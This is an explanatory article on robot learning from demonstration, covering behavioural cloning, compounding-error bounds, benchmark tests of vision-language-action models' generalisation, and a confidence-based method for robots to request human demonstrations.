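# Learning from demonstration: when a robot should generalise and when it should ask for help

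## What does a robot learn from demonstrations, and where does that learning run out?

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning or programming by demonstration, is a way of programming a robot by showing it a task instead of writing code. A person performs the task, the robot records the performance, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into a rule for acting. As Calinon explains in *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)*, this lets people who know a job well but cannot program robots, such as workers on a factory floor, set up the machine themselves. But a robot at work soon encounters situations that nobody showed it.

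### States, actions, demonstrations and policies

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup from a table and drop it in a bin. The *state* is the situation at one moment: the arm's joint angles, whether the gripper is open, and where the cup and bin are. The robot never has the full state, only camera images and joint readings. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. Engineers often use "state" loosely for whatever the sensors deliver, which causes problems only when the sensors miss something important, such as coffee in the cup.

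An *action* is the command the arm carries out in one short time step. A common format has seven numbers: three to move the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it.

A *demonstration* is a recorded example of a person doing the task, stored as states paired with the actions taken in them. The teacher can guide the arm through the motion by hand (kinesthetic teaching), drive it with a joystick or similar device (teleoperation), or do the task by hand in front of a camera. Calinon points out that guiding the arm by hand limits the teacher to a few joints at a time and mostly rules out fast movements. Filming a human hand raises the problem of mapping its motion onto a body with different joints and proportions. If the arm takes ten commands a second and moving the cup to the bin takes ten seconds, one demonstration holds 100 state-action pairs, and fifty demonstrations hold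 5,000.

A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. The most direct way to get one is *behavioural cloning*, which treats the problem as ordinary supervised learning, the technique that trains an image classifier on labelled photographs. Here the observations are the inputs and the teacher's actions are the labels. The algorithm pools all the pairs and adjusts the policy π to maximise

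Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ),

where oₜ is the robot's observation at step t and aₜ is the action that the teacher took. In words, the policy should give high probability to what the teacher did. Nothing in the sum refers to the cup or the bin, so a policy can score well on it and still drop the cup on the floor. There is an alternative, inverse optimal control, in which the algorithm tries to recover the objective behind the actions and discards the particular way in which the teacher reached it. But behavioural cloning is what most large robot policies now start from.

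The simplest clones output one best action, which fails when teachers differ. Suppose a box stands between the cup and the bin, and half the demonstrations pass it on the left and half on the right. A policy that minimises squared error outputs the average of the two, which runs into the box. A *diffusion policy* works much like an image generator, starting from random numbers and removing noise in repeated steps until a plausible movement is left, so one run can go left and the next can go right. It is less clear how much this ability matters in practice. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that the diffusion policies they trained showed little sign of choosing among several strategies.

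A *vision-language-action (VLA) model* is a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Developers start with a network trained on images and text from the web, then train it on robot demonstrations to output actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the idea to RT-2 and puts most recent models at three to seven billion parameters. One of them, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of teleoperated robot data. Some developers now add reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts. Most VLA models for manipulation, like most diffusion policies, output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions that the robot carries out fully or partly before computing new ones.

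### What the demonstrations leave out

An *undemonstrated state* is any situation that does not appear in the demonstrations, whether or not it resembles one that does. Nearly every situation is undemonstrated in this sense, since no camera image repeats exactly. Most are still undemonstrated if similar situations are counted as one. If a table half a metre on each side is divided into five-centimetre squares, there are 100 places for the cup. With eight directions for its handle, ten kinds of cup and five places for the bin, there are 40,000 arrangements, and fifty demonstrations can begin from at most fifty of them. Including lighting, clutter or any other factor would multiply the number of arrangements again, while each extra demonstration would cover at most one more starting arrangement.

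Recording more demonstrations cannot solve this problem. In the field Calinon describes, teachers have patience for only a few demonstrations, and robots are expected to generalise a great deal from them. Larger budgets reduce the shortage but do not end it. Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* that scarce high-quality robot data and limited hardware still kept most research in simplified laboratory settings. Training on web data helps a VLA model name and recognise objects, but Gao and colleagues observe that recognising a new cup is not enough to determine how to grip it. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLA models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

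A second gap comes from the teacher's skill. Competent people rarely make mistakes, so their demonstrations contain many good states and few recoveries from bad ones. ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s, had this problem. The human driver who trained it never strayed far from the correct path, so the network had no examples of how to return to it.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in a system's training or calibration data and those it encounters in use. It often occurs because the robot's surroundings change, as when the office buys new cups or somebody moves the lamp. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car trained only on dry, sunny roads, which may attempt a normal turn in a blizzard and crash. But a policy can also cause the shift through its own actions, even if nothing in the room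 has changed since the demonstrations.

### Compounding error

Suppose the arm is lowering its gripper over the cup and one command is slightly off. The gripper is now a centimetre to the left of where any teacher had it at that height, and the camera view differs a little from every recorded view. The policy has no example of this state, so its next command depends on how the network extrapolates from nearby examples and is more likely to be wrong. That command moves the gripper even farther from the demonstrated positions. A few steps later, a finger catches the rim and knocks the cup over, and no demonstration contains a cup on its side.

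A person would notice the first centimetre of drift and correct it. A robot trained by behavioural cloning learns to do this only if the demonstrations include such corrections. Behavioural cloning fits the policy to the teacher's actions in the states the teacher visited. Goyal (2026) notes in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* that this constrains little about what the policy does after it has drifted, which is when correction is needed.

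In *compounding error*, small mistakes add up along a run until the robot's path is much farther from the teacher's than its accuracy on the demonstrations would suggest. Lazzati and colleagues traced a case in simulation with an arm that had to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet. The human demonstrators paused for several time steps at the handle, perhaps to make sure of their grip, and then pulled. A policy that receives only the current image cannot determine how long the pause has lasted, so it randomly waits or moves. In test runs, the arm departed from the demonstrated behaviour at the handle, entered states the demonstrations didn't cover, and performed poorly from there.

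Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the problem its classical form. Supervised learning assumes that test cases come from the same source as training cases, and imitation breaks the assumption, because the policy's own actions influence the states on which it is later tested. Their bound, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) restate it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is

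J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Here T is the number of steps in the task, J(π) is the expected total cost of a run under the policy, and J(π*) is the expected total cost of a run under the teacher. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the teacher, averaged over the states that the teacher visits.

Until its first mistake, the policy is still on the teacher's path, where it errs at an average rate of ε per step, so the chance of any mistake in T steps is at most Tε. After that mistake, at most T steps remain, and in the worst case each incurs the maximum penalty of 1. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by this worst-case total of T gives the squared term, T²ε.

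A policy that errs once in a thousand steps on the states the teacher visits would average 0.1 mistakes per run of a 100-step task if mistakes did not affect later steps, but the bound allows up to ten. Ross and colleagues also cite a problem constructed by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence, using each prediction as the input to the next. Its expected number of mistakes is T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2, which gives the middle column below.

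| Steps (T) | Mistakes without compounding (Tε) | Mistakes in Kääriäinen's problem | Upper limit (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 40 |

Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the damage, in the example as in the bound.

These numbers assume that each step has a cost between 0 and 1 and that any action that differs from the teacher's counts as an error, however close it is. The error rate is the true rate on the teacher's states, which can be higher than the rate on the recordings. The numbers also assume that the robot works in the same world as the teacher did, so errors caused by new cups or blizzards would be additional. The bound describes the worst case, in which one slip can spoil the rest of the run. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost grows only in proportion to T if the teacher could recover from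 any slip within a few steps and the policy keeps its low error rate on the states it reaches by itself. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims to meet the second condition by having the teacher label those states.

### What newer theory has changed

Since 2024, theorists have replaced the single quadratic law with a range of results, some much better and some much worse. Work from 2024 showed that cloning with the log-probability objective given above can eliminate the penalty for long tasks in some settings. But Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that such results suit discrete choices, like moves on a chessboard, and not motor commands. A clone never reproduces a real-valued command exactly, so if any mismatch counts as an error, it is nearly always wrong and the old bound is uninformative. They proved that if the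 policy is smooth and adds at most simple random noise to one action at a time, the error with continuous actions can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself. If the system does not damp disturbances, no method that learns only from the teacher's ordinary runs can rule out exponential growth.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long action chunks keep errors from growing exponentially in systems that damp disturbances. For other systems, it recommends adding noise to the teacher's movements during recording, so that the data include small deviations and the teacher's corrections. Some policies, including some VLA models, output actions as discrete tokens, which introduces rounding error. *Understanding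 Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that this error grows only polynomially if the system is stable and the policy is suitably smooth.

Lazzati and colleagues instead attribute the benefit of chunks to the use of older observations, which have had less time to drift from the demonstrations. In their analysis, a policy that acts on a deliberately delayed image gains as much protection as one that outputs chunks. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, the ordinary one-step policy succeeded 68.9% of the time, the chunked policy 89.2% and the delayed policy 94.0%. On four harder tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, the chunked policy still outperformed the delayed one.

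The proofs apply to real tasks only to the extent that the arm and its surroundings damp small errors, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Goyal injected small action errors into twelve simulated manipulation tasks and tracked whether they grew or shrank. Most states gave no clear result. In the rest, errors grew more often than they shrank, and letting the policy compute new actions at every step seldom made growing errors shrink.

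### Two responses to an undemonstrated state

Better policies make problems occur later and less often, but the arm will still encounter a cup that nobody showed it. It can then extend what it learned, for example by reaching three centimetres farther left if the cup stands three centimetres to the left of any cup in the recordings. Or it can stop and let a person show it or tell it what to do.

The recordings alone do not settle which response is right. Goel and colleagues point out that if a robot in use meets only states that were never demonstrated, even unlimited demonstrations do not determine what the teacher would do there. Many policies fit the recordings perfectly but give different actions in a new state. Extending a demonstration therefore always requires a further assumption, such as that the right grip moves with the cup. That assumption probably holds if the cup has shifted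 a little, but it is a poor guide if the cup is full of coffee and perhaps should not go in the bin at all.

Instruction can supply what the recordings lack, but it takes somebody's time. Confidence-Based Autonomy, a method from the 2000s, has the robot request a demonstration when its confidence in its next action is low. But Calinon lists how and when a robot should request feedback among the field's open questions.

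## When does a learned action count as generalisation?

*A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) describes a technique that develops policies from "example state to action mappings". Such a policy outputs a command for every observation, including those that resemble nothing in its recordings, so a robot arm will move even when it faces a cup that nobody showed it. The movement counts as generalisation only if it is right and the demonstrations are the reason it is right.

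### A definition and its difficulties

*A Formalism for Learning from Demonstration* puts the field's basic terms into set notation. On its definition, a robot generalises if it successfully repeats a demonstrated behaviour under conditions that differ from those of the demonstration. Let B be the set of all runs that the teacher would accept as examples of the behaviour. The demonstrations are a small part of B. Let R be the set of all runs that the robot can produce with its policy in a particular environment. Learning should then make two sets as small as possible:

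- R \ B, the runs that the robot can produce and the teacher would reject
- B \ R, the runs that the teacher would accept and the robot cannot produce

A run that ends with the cup on the floor belongs to R \ B. If the robot cannot get the cup to the bin from the far corner of the table, all the successful runs from that corner belong to B \ R. In practice R \ B matters more. A robot that always passes an obstacle on the left leaves every right-hand route in B \ R, but this is not a problem.

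Nobody writes B down. The *Formalism* gives the example of a teacher who moves a robot arm across a table and stops it above a green cube. The teacher may want the robot to follow the same path, or to reach the end point by any path. The end point could be a fixed position on the table, the place above this cube, or the place above any green object. Further demonstrations rule out some of these readings, but in general the recordings cannot establish which one the teacher had in mind. "Correct" therefore refers to what the teacher wanted, so a robot can be wrong even if it extends a demonstration consistently.

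The *Formalism*'s definition also doesn't depend on why the robot succeeded, so an arm that jerks at random and knocks the cup into the bin could count as generalising. Under a stricter definition, a robot generalises only when it acts correctly in a situation that no demonstration covered, and does so because of what it learned from the demonstrations.

An experimenter can test why a robot acts as it does by changing the scene and running the policy again. The action should adapt to changes that matter to the task, so if someone moves the cup, the gripper should follow it to its new place. Repainting the wall doesn't matter to the task, so it should leave the action unchanged. Both tests are necessary, because an arm that only repeats one recording would pass the second.

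### Five ways to handle a new situation

Suppose the teacher recorded the cup task with the cup 20 centimetres from the table's left edge, and again at 30 centimetres. A robot could use these and other recordings in increasingly flexible ways.

| Method | What happens in the cup task | Evidence that the robot does more than in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | The robot sends one recorded series of commands again, wherever the cup is. | |
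| Copying the nearest demonstration | With the cup at 24 cm, the robot replays the 20 cm recording and reaches 4 cm too far left. | With the cup at 20 cm and then at 30 cm, the robot selects the matching recording each time. |
| Interpolating between demonstrations | The robot blends the recordings and reaches to 24 cm. | The gripper closes on the cup at positions where no demonstration closed it. |
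| Recombining learned steps | The robot knows how to open a drawer and how to pick up a cup, and it puts the cup in the drawer. | The robot completes a sequence that no recording contains, although recordings contain each step. |
| Inferring the goal and reaching it another way | The cup is too wide for the gripper, so the robot pushes it off the table's edge into the bin. | The robot succeeds with a method that no recording of the task contains, and abandons the method when the goal changes. |

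A robot that exactly replays a demonstrated grasp is not generalising, even when it picks up a cup that stands a centimetre out of place. The grasp works because the gripper opens wider than the cup, which leaves room for the shift, and the robot's commands would have been the same with no cup on the table.

Copying the nearest demonstration is a weak form of generalisation, because the scene affects which demonstration the robot copies. If the teacher records the task at every centimetre, a robot that only copies will never miss by more than half a centimetre, and it may succeed as often as a robot that interpolates. The success rate alone is therefore not enough to identify the method. The tester has to know where the gaps between demonstrations are, and place test cases in gaps wider than the position error the gripper can tolerate.

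Interpolation assumes that the right action changes smoothly from one recorded case to the next. This is reasonable for a cup on an empty table, but it fails where teachers act differently, for example when some pass a box on the left and others on the right. Extrapolating to a cup at 40 centimetres requires the same assumption to hold beyond the recorded range, where there is no recording on the far side to limit the error.

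When a robot recombines steps, it has to start each one in the state where the last one ended. It may have to open a drawer while holding a cup, even if every recording shows an empty gripper opening the drawer. A fair test first checks that the robot can do each step alone. Otherwise, failing at the combination might only mean that the robot never learned to open drawers.

The highest level is the hardest to establish. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) describes a demonstration of GEN-1.5, a model from the robotics company Generalist. Researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana crosswise against the table and swept with it. When the researchers gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the dustpan with its other hand instead of sweeping, then tipped them into the bowl. Nobody had taught it to use either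 object in this task.

The banana case may require only interpolation, since the sweeping motion stays much the same. The dustpan case is better evidence of generalisation, because the robot changed its method while the goal stayed the same. But the model learned from a very large amount of human manipulation data, and people often push things onto dustpans. The robot certainly recombined parts of what it had learned, but only a search of the training data could show whether it did more than that.

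### Four borderline cases

A takeover is a period in which a person controls the robot directly. Suppose the arm is about to miss a cup and an operator uses a joystick to steer the arm to the right place. The policy did not produce those commands, so the movement is not generalisation, and a test that counts the run as the robot's success overstates what the robot has learned. The movement can still become a demonstration. The training data for π0.7, a VLA model from Physical Intelligence, included human interventions of this kind (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). Once a policy has trained on such a recording, the state in which the operator took over is a demonstrated one.

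The same reasoning applies to an action that the teacher has just supplied on request. If the robot stops and the operator enters the exact gripper position, the robot is only carrying out the operator's answer. Less specific help is harder to classify. Ai and colleagues had a person talk π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". No robot recording contained the task. The person chose the steps and their order, while the policy worked out how to move the arm, so the individual movements can count as generalisation but the plan cannot.

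When the robot performs the same action alone the next day, it may be recalling the demonstration or generalising from it. If the cup stands where it stood yesterday, the robot has learned the action but is only recalling it. If the cup has moved by ten centimetres and the robot adjusts its reach, it is generalising, and the teacher's answer is one of the examples it generalises from. Coping with a difference too small to require a different movement does not count as generalisation. π0.7 is again a mixed case. Ai and colleagues used the spoken instructions from coaching sessions on five tasks to train a second policy, which then issued the instructions without a person. Performance roughly matched that of the coached runs. The robot was now recalling the plan, but it still had no recorded movements for those tasks to recall.

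The last case is a robot that moves correctly but ignores its instruction. Somebody says "put the white cup in the bin", and the arm does so. Then somebody types a string of random letters, and the arm does exactly the same thing. The policy did not use the words, so it cannot have generalised to new phrasing. It may still have generalised to a new cup position, if the cup had moved and the gripper followed it. Generalisation has to be judged separately for each kind of change, and a single successful run is not enough to judge it. Testing whether the robot uses its instruction takes another run with a different one.

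### Known tasks in altered scenes

Such additional runs were rare until recently. Most developers of VLA models report results on LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's tests repeat the training tasks with the same instructions and objects, and with barely visible changes to the starting positions. A policy could therefore do well by copying the nearest demonstration.

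Zhou and colleagues built a version with larger changes. They altered the objects' colour, texture or size, moved the objects, reworded the instruction, changed the task, or replaced the surroundings. They ran each task 50 times with OpenVLA, an open-source VLA model, and with π0 and its successor π0.5. Models that had exceeded 90% on the standard tests almost always failed when the objects moved or the task changed slightly. On one group of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time after the objects were moved, while the other two never succeeded. When they increased the displacement gradually, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond 0.2 units of distance, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4.

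Individual trials suggest that the policies had learned to reach for a familiar position rather than follow the instruction or recognise the object. When told to put salad dressing in a basket, the arm picked up alphabet soup if the soup stood where the dressing usually was. If the researchers removed the dressing, the arm closed its gripper on air at the usual place. When the instruction was "xxx", it still fetched the dressing. In another test, the robot could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction combined the two tasks.

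*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covered more models and more kinds of change. Its benchmark has 10,030 tasks, which vary seven aspects of the original scenes and fall into five levels of difficulty. The success rates below, in per cent, come from the study in which the team first varied each aspect separately. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA that also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist.

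| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 15.8 | 59.7 |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1 | 6.6 | 37.2 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 61.0 | 81.5 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Background textures | 25.3 | 78.5 | 92.4 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 79.4 | 76.7 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 70.4 | 77.1 |

π0 did far better with a new layout here than with moved objects in LIBERO-PRO, and the layout category explains part of the difference. It mixes scenes in which the target has moved with scenes that merely contain extra objects. Fei and colleagues separated the two and found that extra objects did little harm to several models, including π0, while moving the target caused large drops. The arm's starting pose does not alter the task at all, yet it was among the most damaging changes. A policy that begins off the demonstrated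 path is in the same trouble as one that compounding error has carried there.

To test whether high scores in the wording row reflected language understanding, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often as before on tasks that involve picking out an object, and got much worse only on long tasks with several stages. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. Keeping the same action was correct when only the wording changed, but the policy also kept it when the new instruction called for a different action.

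More varied training removes some of this weakness. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes and continued training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With new camera viewpoints it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with new starting poses only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same software produced the training runs and the tests, so the improvement is partly due to the model having seen similar scenes. It shows that the model can learn to handle the kinds of change included in its training, but is weak evidence that it can handle other kinds.

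The best models no longer show the collapses recorded in 2025 when a known task changes modestly. By October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for a new model trained on the official demonstrations, 2.1 points above π0.5. The new model succeeded 96.2% of the time with altered starting poses. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the objects remained difficult.

### Homes and tasks the robot has not seen

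Simulated tabletop tasks are a narrow test of a model built for homes. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model whose training included about 400 hours of household work by wheeled robots in about 100 homes, plus data from other robots and from the web. The researchers then put robots in three real homes that were not in the training data and told them to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer or clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials per task in each home. Many tasks took two to five minutes, and the model itself divided instructions such as "place the dishes in the sink" into steps.

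The robots succeeded consistently on a variety of tasks in each home. The scores give partial credit, so a robot that puts half the dishes in the sink gets about 50%, though the kitchen's owner might call that a failure. Physical Intelligence, which developed the model, speaks of "meaningful generalization to entirely new environments" but calls the model "far from perfect".

A more informative experiment varied the number of homes in the training data. The researchers trained versions of the model on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They gave every version the same number of distinct training samples, so adding locations increased the variety of the data but not the amount. Average performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally improved with the number of locations. The 104-location version, which had not seen the test homes, performed about as well as a version trained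 on data from them.

That result depended on the rest of the training data. When the researchers trained only on household runs, without data from other robots or the web, performance was much worse, even for a version trained in the test homes. Web data made no significant difference to the household tasks overall, but without it the robot was much worse at picking out objects from categories missing from its robot data.

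Developers released several larger or more capable models in 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's latest, released in November, as the company's most capable VLA model. Ai and colleagues tested several kinds of generalisation separately for π0.7, released in April. Its success rate was often above 90% on tasks in its training data, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them.

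The new tasks included pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones, all of which are short. π0.7 could not load the air fryer from a single request, so a person had to coach it through the steps.

The shirt-folding test comes closest to the top of the graded series. Ai and colleagues had recorded folding mainly on a small two-armed robot, and they tested π0.7 on a larger, heavier pair of industrial arms for which they had no folding data. People operating the small robot often approached the cloth with a tilted gripper. On the large arms, π0.7 used a vertical grasp, which better suited the arms' reach and position. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time. Because π0.7 achieved the same goal with a different grasp, it is unlikely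 that it was simply copying.

Other tests used instructions that contradicted the recorded demonstrations, so a policy that ignored its instructions would fail them. In all the recordings of clearing a table, rubbish went in the rubbish bin and dishes went in a separate tub. The researchers asked for the reverse, and π0.7 did much better than earlier models. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, having recorded only the opposite direction. For this task it needed pictures of the intended result, which a separate model generated from the instruction.

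Generalist's success rates for GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 measure different things. Generalist's *GEN-1* reports an average of 99%, against 64% for earlier models, on tasks for which the model received an hour of robot data each. That shows reliability on demonstrated tasks. The GEN-1.5 figures are better evidence of generalisation. In those tests, a person performs a short task once, in 3 to 12 seconds, with a pair of hand-held grippers, and the robot then attempts it from new starting positions without retraining. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% across ten tasks, such as twisting the lid off a jar. The average was 83% after brief training on about 50 demonstrations per task, five minutes of data in all.

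One demonstration cannot teach a robot how to grip or how hard to twist. Li reports that Generalist compares the procedure to reminding the model of something it almost knows how to do. Most of the generalisation therefore comes from the earlier training, and the demonstration shows the robot which of its abilities to use.

### Instructions with nothing valid to do

In all these tests the robot has a task that it can complete. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) examines what happens when it does not. Hou and colleagues altered the instructions for LIBERO tasks so that each one contradicted itself, named an object that was not there, described a spatial relation that was false in the scene, or demanded something physically impossible. Each of the 1,413 altered tasks appeared once in the ordinary format and once with an added request to check whether the task made sense, giving 2,826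 in total. They ran eight VLA models on every altered task from five starting states and compared each run with one in which the same model received the valid instruction.

All eight models completed the original task less often when the instruction was invalid, but most still did so more than half the time. π0.5 completed 94.5% of the valid tasks and still carried out the original task in 77.2% of runs with invalid instructions. It did so in 93.8% of runs with self-contradictory instructions, almost the same rate as with the matching valid ones, and in 59.0% of runs with impossible requests. OpenVLA's rate fell much further, from 78.7% to 22.5%.

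The trials in which a policy acted on "xxx" or a blank instruction make it more likely that these models react to the scene and give the words little weight. π0.5's result could also be explained more charitably, since a person who hears a garbled request in a familiar kitchen may guess what the speaker meant and do the usual thing. The benchmark measures movements, so it cannot rule this out. But if a person asks for an object that is not there, handing over the usual one is a poor guess.

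Failure to complete the task doesn't prove that the robot detected the problem, either. Hou and colleagues looked at cases in which a model succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the invalid one. The arm still made, on average, 59% to 74% of its normal approach towards the original object, depending on the model. They call this "Failed Persistence", meaning that the robot keeps trying to do the task but drops or misses something. They also report that the first 20 movements closely resembled those of the valid run, but this is weaker evidence because both runs start from the same pose and an arm can't move far in 20 steps.

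Asking the models to check the instruction did not reliably help. With the added request, π0-FAST, a variant of π0, completed the original task less often under invalid instructions (down 20.8 percentage points), but also succeeded less often on valid tasks (down 38.8 points). The extra text had mostly disrupted the policy. OpenVLA showed a similar pattern, with drops of 5.4 and 20.2 points respectively.

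The models' output format and training data help explain their failures. The models output arm movements and have no separate way to decline a task. Their LIBERO demonstrations show completed tasks, so they include no examples where the right action is to do nothing.

### The scaling view and the memorisation critique

There are two competing explanations for this evidence. The first, the scaling view, is that robots fail in new situations because their training was too narrow, and that broader data will leave fewer situations far from everything the robot has seen. The second, the memorisation critique, is that the policies mostly recall movements that go with familiar scenes, and that they score highly because the tests are too close to the training data.

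The scaling view has a good answer to the objection that there are too many arrangements to demonstrate. The 40,000 arrangements of cup and bin combine only 123 separate values (100 for the cup's place, 8 for its handle, 10 for its kind and 5 for the bin's place). A policy that learns to handle each factor separately needs examples of the values, not of every arrangement, and every new home brings new cups, lamps and tables. The experiment with 104 locations supports this directly, because it increased the variety of the data while holding the amount fixed. Ai and colleagues found the same for tasks. They trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse on new short tasks, while the second did not suffer in the same way.

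More data does not always help. Ai and colleagues sorted shirt-folding recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. With ordinary training, adding poorer recordings could make the model worse. Performance kept improving only when each recording had labels for its speed, quality and mistakes, so that the model could learn from a clumsy fold without imitating it.

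The argument from 123 values also requires policies to treat the factors separately, and Fei and colleagues have evidence that at least one policy does not. They tested OpenVLA-OFT under single changes and pairs of changes, with 2,000 runs for each condition. Pairs of changes reduced performance more than the single changes would predict if their effects were independent. A new kitchen changes the light, the background and the camera angle at once, so a robot that copes with each change alone may still fail there. It is not yet known whether broader training removes this interaction.

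The strongest evidence for the memorisation critique is the arm that grasps at a missing bottle. A policy that located its target before reaching would have no reason to reach for the usual spot when the bottle was gone. A drop in success under new lighting is weaker evidence, because it might only mean that the robot could not see as well. Critics can also question the newer successes, since Ai and colleagues concede that, with so much training data, they cannot say definitively which tasks are unseen. They did not deliberately collect data for the new tasks, but the training data may include related skills under other names. The more data a developer collects, the harder it becomes to show that a success required more than a close match to that data.

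Yet recall alone does not explain the reversed table-clearing or the vertical grasp on the large arms well, because the most familiar movement would have been wrong in both cases. The critique fits models trained on a few narrow tasks better than it fits the broadest models of 2026. It also matters less than it seems for a robot that works only in familiar situations, since a robot that has memorised enough examples will still put the cup in the bin.

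Even with broader training data, π0.5 is still poor at giving up a task when the instruction stops making sense, though it has become good at keeping to a task through changes that should not matter. The version tested on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the scene but keeps the task valid, scored about 86%. ConflictVLA-Bench keeps the scene the same and makes the instruction invalid, and the version tested there carried on with the old task in more than three-quarters of runs.

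## How does a robot that asks for instruction differ from one that generalises?

The VLA models in those tests moved regardless of the instruction, because movement was their only output. A robot that asks for instruction still generalises, but it can also make a *help request*, which means pausing to seek a person's input instead of executing its chosen action. The method in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) chooses between acting and asking before every action, so the same robot may generalise from an old demonstration at one moment and request a new one at the next.

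### How the method works

Confidence-Based Autonomy gives the robot a short list of ready-made actions, such as "forward", "left" and "right", and describes its state with a few numbers. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, picks an action for each state and returns a *confidence*, the robot's estimate of how likely that action is to be right. Chernova and Veloso use "demonstration" to mean one state paired with one action, so a minute of driving in their simulator yields about 300 demonstrations.

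The part of the method that asks for help, Confident Execution, works as follows:

1. When an action ends, the robot reads its sensors to get the current state.
2. It measures the distance d from this state to the nearest demonstrated one.
3. The classifier returns an action and its confidence c.
4. If d < τ_dist and c > τ_conf, the robot carries out the action.
5. If either test fails, the robot pauses and requests a demonstration. When the teacher enters an action, the robot adds it to the data, retrains the classifier, recalculates both thresholds (τ_dist and τ_conf) and carries out the teacher's action.

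The robot starts with no data, a distance threshold of zero and an infinite confidence threshold, so it asks for instruction at every step. As the data grow, more states pass both tests and the robot asks less often.

The robot keeps reading its sensors while it waits. If the scene changes before the teacher responds, the robot pairs the answer with the latest state, since that is probably the one the teacher was looking at. If the new scene passes both tests, the robot resumes without an answer.

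The other part, Corrective Demonstration, lets the teacher correct a mistake the robot made while acting alone. The teacher enters the action the robot should have taken, and the robot stores it with the state in which it made the mistake. For example, if a simulated car drives too close behind another, the teacher can indicate that it should have changed lanes.

Chernova's doctoral thesis, *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration* (2009), reports how a Sony Aibo robot dog used an early version of this method to learn to walk a circuit of corridors, guided by three infrared distance readings. The Aibo requested 53 demonstrations over five circuits, then completed ten more circuits without help. Each circuit took at least 26 actions, so the Aibo chose at least 77 actions itself during the first five.

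### Unfamiliar states and the distance threshold

An *unfamiliar state* is an undemonstrated state that is far from every demonstrated one. Chernova and Veloso set the threshold for "far" at three times the average distance from a demonstrated state to its nearest demonstrated neighbour.

Suppose a two-armed robot clears cups from a long table. Its state is a single number, the cup's distance from the left end, and its two actions are picking the cup up with the left arm or the right. In the demonstrations, the teacher used the left arm for cups at 10, 15, 20, 25 and 31 centimetres, and the right arm for cups at 29, 35, 40, 45 and 50. The nearest-neighbour distances average 4.2 centimetres, which makes the threshold 12.6. A cup at 55 centimetres is only 5 from the nearest demonstrated cup, so it passes the distance test. A cup at 70 centimetres is 20 from the nearest, so the robot asks.

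A confidence check alone might not have stopped the robot. A classifier that divides the table at about 30 centimetres can assign very high confidence to the right arm at 70 centimetres, because that point is far to the right of the dividing line, even though the arm may not reach that far.

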